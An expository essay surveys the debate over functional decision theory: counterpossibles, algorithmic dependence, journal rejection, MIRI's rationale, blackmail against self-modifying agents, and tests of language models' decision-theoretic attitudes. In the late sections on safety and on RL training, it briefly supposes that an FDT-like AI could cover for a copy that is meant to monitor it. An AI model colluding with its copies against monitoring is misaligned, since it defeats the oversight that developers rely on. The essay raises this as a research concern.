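An FDT agent also has to know which things in the world depend on its algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only whether people are Scottish or English. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, the predictor can beat chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. If q is the predictor's accuracy, EDT assigns one-boxing a value of q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing a value of (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it recommends one-boxing once q passes 50.05 percent. FDT seems to treat the link with nationality as merely statistical and so to recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the case for FDT was supposed to rest partly on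 its recommending one-boxing there.

Several readers replied that two-boxing is correct here. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, an Englishwoman cannot get the million whatever she does. An EDT agent who knew her own nationality would take both boxes too, because she would learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice. This seems right, and it fits FDT's original distinction between predictors and lesions. Demski also doubts that FDT's supporters should want to one-box against such a weak predictor. But he shares some of MacAskill's concern, because FDT-like theories two-box more often than he would like, including in some formal models.

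MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose a physical process both inclines people to one-box and puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually became more complicated until it amounted to an agent making predictions, at some point a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's recommendation to one-boxing. Demski answers that every theory has such points, since an agent who prefers an act worth 1 to an act worth 0.999 will also switch after a small change in those values.

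The comparison is not quite fair, because that agent switches when her options are almost equally good. If a process either counts as running the FDT agent's algorithm or does not, one-boxing jumps from being $1,000 worse than two-boxing to being $979,000 better once the process counts, assuming a 99 percent accurate predictor. FDT can avoid the jump if dependence comes in degrees, but then it needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT needs an account of this similarity and that none exists.

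Worse, there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, which is a different algorithm. If the sign marks a *positive* number in the foreign country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that which algorithm the foreign calculator runs depends entirely on how we interpret the displays. Whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm would then depend on interpretation too, and so would FDT's advice. If we allow any interpretation, some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

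One reader replied that it makes no difference whether a simulation outputs "two-box" or "deux boîtes", as long as its outputs correspond to the agent's in the way that matters to the problem. This deals with the calculators, but it doesn't specify which correspondences matter, so it doesn't rule out the economy. Demski agrees that the economy example points to one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. He thinks we need facts about which computations are happening for other purposes too, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering, which is a reason to look for an account but does not provide one.

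The question came up again in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, when Nick Beckstead of the funder Open Philanthropy asked how he could estimate the number of extra votes his decision to vote was worth. Demski proposed asking how strongly other people's decisions correlate with one's own, after setting aside some of what one knows, and called this "the EDT answer". FDT was supposed to separate the correlations that matter from those that do not, but Demski, one of its defenders, had to rely on correlation itself.

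### How far Demski's replies go

Demski responds to the charge of incoherence by appealing to logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that an agent has not yet proved or refuted. It keeps many virtues of ordinary probability without requiring the agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, so the agent can give some probability to a claim that is in fact contradictory. Demski thinks this largely answers the objection, but concedes that logical induction does not provide the counterfactuals FDT needs. Researchers had so far used it only to work out what a given output would be evidence for, which is closer to EDT.

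He also offers two toy models. In "modal UDT", which uses the logic of provability, a situation counts as possible if the agent cannot prove that it does not hold. The agent therefore has a well-defined set of alternatives to compare, even though she will take only one act. The other model treats a decision problem as a game tree with a single player, who follows UDT. It handles Bomb without supposing anything impossible, but it does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. MIRI had been working on the problem for some years by then. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein had tried one approach based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs.

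The toy models produce exact recommendations in special cases, but modal UDT does not use the graphs in the 2017 formula, and Demski finds it a little awkward to call either model an example of FDT. He also concedes that specifying these counterfactuals is so difficult that it would seem damning to him if some other theory could avoid the problem.

Demski's defence is that no other theory can avoid imagining mathematical falsehoods either. He argued that physics is mathematics, so a CDT agent who imagines acting differently is also imagining a mathematical falsehood. He withdrew this argument after a commenter pointed out that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Yudkowsky and Soares had made a related claim, that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagrees.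 He says that when we imagine someone taking one box, we also imagine her decision function producing that choice, which is not impossible.

CDT does have its own difficulties in a deterministic world. Melissa Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* tries to resolve a dilemma that Adam Elga posed about them, and Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) argues that the standard theories of counterfactuals cause problems for CDT. But supposing that the past or the laws of nature were different is not obviously as bad as supposing that arithmetic were different. Demski's best remaining case is a computer program that can prove what it will do. An EDT agent in that position gives every other act probability zero, so it cannot condition on any of them. This is a real problem for EDT, but it is far from showing that every theory needs counterpossibles.

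### Has anyone solved the problem since?

No account of these counterfactuals has won general acceptance. Kocurek considers the problem solvable and lists several existing approaches, including ranking impossible worlds by their similarity to ours and extending causal graphs to include mathematical facts. He favours treating a counterpossible as a change in what the agent's words mean. An agent who supposes "A and not A" is using "not" in a nonstandard way, and a theorist who describes her in standard terms can still give her coherent probabilities. This is a plausible answer to Schwarz's worry about coherence, but Kocurek admits that it is not a complete theory, because a sentence can be reinterpreted in very many ways and the agent must pick out the reasonable ones. Logicians were still publishing on the subject in June 2026, when *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) appeared.

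A commenter on MacAskill's post proposed that FDT could avoid counterpossibles by defining the right act as the one an agent would take if a designer who follows CDT had built it for a known problem. The design causes both the agent's act and any later forecast of it, so for Newcomb's problem the designer would build a one-boxer. The commenter acknowledged that the difficulty then becomes specifying what the designer knew at the time.

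In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that unless a predictor simulates an agent exactly, there is no fact about how the predictor's algorithm would have differed if the agent's had. If so, FDT gives no advice even in the original Newcomb's problem. The post also presents a new case in which one predictor checks for a gene that almost perfectly matches people's choices, and another runs simulations that err in exactly the same cases as the gene. FDT recommends taking two boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second, although they always make the same forecast. An FDT agent can reply that only the simulation depends on her reasoning, but justifying that reply requires an account of dependence that FDT lacks.

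### The journals

Schwarz's referee report shows how much these gaps mattered to the paper's rejection. The paper had already gone through one round of revision. Schwarz thought it made a significant point but fell short on clarity, treatment of earlier work and coherence of argument. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes wrote as if the agent should suppose that she performs an act, and sometimes as if she should suppose that FDT recommends it. Schwarz also found their criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". He denied that the editors rejected the paper because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5 percent of submissions, and he thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions.

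The Journal of Philosophy's later acceptance of "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Levinstein and Soares, supports him. In an earlier version, presented at a 2017 workshop, they acknowledged that FDT would need a better theory of counterpossibles to succeed. They set that problem aside and argued from cases in which they thought the relevant dependence was clear. In one, Death predicts where an agent will be, and she can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus. Dying in either city is worth 0 to her and surviving there 1,000. Dying on Olympus is worth 500, because she gets to talk to the gods, and surviving there −1. Wherever Death goes, one of the cities would have been better than Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. FDT and EDT recommend it, and she gets 500 rather than 0.

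Academic philosophers were therefore willing to publish FDT even though its central notion was undefined, but persuading them has been harder. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that no academic decision theorist accepts the theory, and corrected the post after learning that Levinstein does not accept it either. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, attributes much of the academics' lack of interest to a disagreement about what decision theory is for. That disagreement may explain why they dismiss FDT's verdict in Bomb, but the objections about counterpossibles and shared algorithms would stand without it.

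## Does making AGI safe depend on settling this dispute?

Bensinger explained in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI's researchers studied decision theory because they thought puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination revealed gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. CDT and EDT give strange advice because of those gaps. The researchers' aim was not to have someone program FDT into an AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MIRI feared that developers who built an AGI without understanding its reasoning could not predict how it would behave or find out why it had gone wrong.

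Someone who knew no probability theory could, with enough trial and error, build a machine that reasons about probabilities. Evolution produced human beings that way. But the builder could not tell in advance which designs were promising or trace a fault to its cause. Bensinger also compares decision theory to the law of gravity. Building a rocket looks nothing like discovering that law, but knowing the law makes a rocket much easier to build.

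Soares, whom Bensinger quotes, describes the whole AI problem as a search for an action that scores high on a function f, where f takes an action and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. Decision theory matters because there are several ways to read "if the AI takes that action". In Newcomb's problem, for example, f ranks two-boxing higher on CDT's reading and one-boxing higher on FDT's. A faster computer would not help an AI that was searching with the wrong f.

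The choice of f matters more for software than for people. In most textbook problems, the agent acts on the world from outside. An AI program runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about, and other people can copy it, simulate it or read its code. MIRI's researchers call the study of such agents embedded agency. It can be hard to say where such an agent ends and its environment begins. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a program that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its own motherboard into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. They also imagine an AI that might overheat because some options take more computation than others. A model that treats the agent's action as indivisible could miss this risk.

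An AI's own programmers can predict its choices because they know how it works, so the predictor need not be supernatural. Suppose the AI plays a prisoner's dilemma with them. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose also that the programmers predict the AI's choice with 90 percent accuracy and make the same choice they predict. A CDT agent would defect even though its expected payoff is 1.8 from cooperating (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) and only 1.2 from defecting (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3).

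### Would a flawed agent repair itself?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI using CDT would only partly fix its decision theory, even if it noticed how badly CDT performed, so its designers would still have work to do.

Suppose a CDT agent is about to be copied and then play the same prisoner's dilemma against its copy, but it can rewrite its own code before the copying. If it leaves its code unchanged, it and its copy will both defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and get 2 each. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the copy to cooperate.

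Suppose the agent misses this chance and gets another after the copying. It can no longer affect what the copy does, so it keeps CDT and defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

The agent has the same goal on both occasions, but it calculates different effects. So a CDT agent that expects to be predicted will modify itself to respond to predictions based on its modified code, while still ignoring predictions based on its earlier code.

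This leaves it open to what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. A researcher who has an AI's original source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. Doing so would benefit the AI, because a researcher studying the original code could predict the rewrite and would then not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that the prediction depends on the original code, which the rewrite cannot affect. If the researcher predicts that it will pay, rewriting itself would only make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million. It therefore declines, and it might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from making the change.

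Choosing whole policies does not solve this, because a version of CDT that picks the best policy refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in retro blackmail. To refuse in both cases, the agent has to treat the researcher's forecast as depending on the same algorithm as its own choice, and nobody has a full account of that dependence.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce hold that it is rational for an agent's choices to be inconsistent over time in this way. Only a rewrite made before the copying causes the copy to cooperate, and causal theorists think an agent should respond to such changes in what it can bring about.

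An AI's designers do not have to decide which side is right, because both can accept that an AI that follows CDT and can rewrite itself will stop following CDT if it expects to face the right kind of predictor. Both can also accept that it will resist some changes that would have served it better. Once it had stopped following CDT, anyone who had studied it as a CDT agent would be dealing with a different agent. Soares and Fallenstein concede that no real system could carry out CDT's calculations in full, but they expect a system that approximates CDT to have roughly the same faults.

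The argument has much less bearing on whether the AI would be safe. In these examples the agent fails to get what *it* wants, which is bad for people only if they want the same thing. Making an AI with harmful goals hard to blackmail would not make it safer. Cooperation between copies could even be dangerous. Developers may want one copy of a system to monitor another, and a selfish FDT agent might cover for its copy, expecting the copy to do the same. A selfish CDT agent would not have this reason to cover for its copy.

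### How philosophers would design an agent

Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A twin who cares about the other's sentence as much as her own wants to minimize the total. If the other is silent, the total is two years if she is silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, so she stays silent even if she follows CDT. A CDT agent with enough pride also refuses to pay a blackmailer, because she would rather be ruined than give in. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced cooperative people in this way, without giving them a different decision theory.

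Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. This is doubtful for AI, because a program, unlike a person, might deal every day with people who have read its source code. Designers could still use Schwarz's method and make the program care about its copies or hate giving in to threats. But a vengeful AI would not obviously be safer, and getting an AI to care about others in the right way is already a large part of the alignment problem. FDT has a similar drawback, since an FDT agent also lets the virus run if the researcher wrongly expected it to pay.

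Schwarz adds that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime has to consider the environment it will operate in. MacAskill takes a similar view at the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He expects the best procedure to code into an AI to be "far messier" than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on particular facts about the world and on the agent's computing power. But he credits the community around LessWrong with asking what sort of agent to be, a question academic decision theorists seldom discuss.

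Bensinger could accept most of this. He does not expect building AGI to look like decision theory either, and claims only that the builders will need the theory to understand what they are building. Schwarz and MacAskill do not argue against that claim. Both were judging FDT rather than assessing what AGI safety requires. Schwarz was discussing how to design a successful agent for a world like ours, and MacAskill mentioned AI only in passing. The decision theorists who favoured two-boxing in the 2020 PhilPapers survey were answering a question about Newcomb's problem, so their answers are not evidence of what they would want in an AI.

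Paul Christiano thinks there is little left to dispute on the engineering question. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript of an outtake from his interview with Robert Wiblin for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he distinguishes two disagreements. The first, between causal and evidential reasoning, exists among both philosophers and LessWrong's readers. The second is about updatelessness, or whether to follow the policy that looked best before one made any observations. He thinks the second is largely about words, because people who build AI want to know how a machine should decide, while philosophers want to know what "right" means. He hopes nobody would build an AI that uses CDT, and says causal theorists would advise against it because of the bad consequences. He admits that philosophers do not think much about the question.

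The self-modification argument supports him. CDT, like MacAskill's global CDT, tells a designer to judge a design by its effects, and the design affects every later forecast of what the AI will do. So a designer who believes in CDT has reason to build an AI that refuses to give in to blackmail and cooperates with its copies. Schwarz is only a partial exception, because he would build an agent that follows CDT but give it desires that lead to much the same behaviour.

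The two sides could still disagree about an AI that meets a similar system built independently. A designer's choices don't affect how that other system behaves unless it can examine the AI or learn about it. If it can't, a designer who follows CDT has no reason to make the AI cooperate. A designer who follows FDT might have a reason, but would first have to know whether the two systems' algorithms are similar enough.

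### Would the theory apply to real AI systems?

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed "highly reliable agent design", the wider MIRI research programme that included its decision theory. The programme sought a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and decide, including how it should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Dewey gave this work about a 25 percent chance of applying to advanced AI. Even if it reached maturity and people did little other alignment research, he gave it only about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI. He lowered this to around 10 percent after considering the alternatives, chiefly training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or earn human approval. He knew of no case in which a complete theoretical description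 of this kind had helped anyone fix a real AI system.

Dewey was much more favourable to the philosophy. He agreed that CDT is an unsatisfying description of how an AI should decide. He was also fairly sure, mostly from conversations with a few philosophers who had studied the work closely, that MIRI had significantly advanced decision theory. His doubts about the work's use for safety did not depend on agreeing with Schwarz or MacAskill.

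Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that the first powerful AI systems might not look like the ideal reasoners MIRI studied. He argued that UDT did little to explain AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays a video game, and he expected it to do equally little to explain the first powerful systems. Someone replied that CDT, game theory and probability theory had helped people build such programs, so a successful theory of embedded agency might one day be as useful. Shah agreed that it might, but said that if powerful AI came soon, he would be surprised if the theory became that useful in time.

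Still, he found it plausible that people would need MIRI's kind of understanding to align systems *much* more capable than humans, and also plausible that they wouldn't. He proposed making the earlier systems safe by working directly on machine learning techniques, and then using those systems to help solve MIRI's problems.

Soares and Fallenstein's argument does not rule out this plan. They showed that a CDT agent would not turn itself into a satisfactory one, but an AI can help people study a theory without following it. Checking the AI's work may be the harder part. People can check a proof about a well-defined theory, but experts who agree on every fact in Bomb still disagree about which box to take.

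Companies have since built their most capable systems by training large neural networks, which fits Shah's expectation. MIRI has shifted its emphasis from technical research to policy and public communication. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

### How language models choose

Some researchers now study the decision theory of existing AI systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created a test called DTBench, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of its questions. The test has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and measure how well a model reasons. A model that guessed would get 40 percent of them right. A second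 expert checked every answer, so the test's creators think a perfect reasoner would score close to 100 percent. The other 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing, and do not count towards its score. Separating reasoning from attitudes matters because a model could know exactly what CDT recommends and still reject it.

Simpler tests suggest that language models favour one-boxing. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model in an informal test took one box. A follow-up with models from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, has its main findings in its title. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion problem. ("Thirder" refers to their answer to a separate puzzle about probability.)

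Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single theory that recommended both one-boxing and smoking, but giving both answers doesn't show that the models follow FDT. Both problems are well known, so the models may be repeating answers from their training text. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons, and that different wording might change its choice. An agent that applied FDT consistently would one-box and also cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but in some pilot tests models chose to cooperate less often than they chose to one-box.

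Training can also shift a model's preferences. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning on the language model Kimi K2.6. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. In this version, the better attempts are those that score above their group's average.

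In a twin prisoner's dilemma, this rule favours defection. Suppose, with the payoffs from the earlier example, that a share p of the attempts cooperate and each attempt plays against another chosen at random. Cooperators score 2p on average and defectors 2p + 1. The average for the whole group is p + 1, so cooperators fall below it by 1 − p and defectors exceed it by p. As long as the group contains some of each, training makes defection more common. If this continues until every attempt defects, they all score 1, although they would all have scored 2 by cooperating.

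After such training, Kimi became more favourable to CDT, without anyone having to decide that CDT was correct. Training compares attempts much as a CDT agent compares acts, by how well each does against a given mix of opponents. The same post calls for measurements in more realistic settings and for research on how to prevent the effect, since the decision-theoretic attitudes of more powerful models may matter a great deal. Developers who wanted to prevent it would have to decide how they want copies of a model to treat each other. Copies that cooperate can achieve more together, but they may be worse at monitoring each other.
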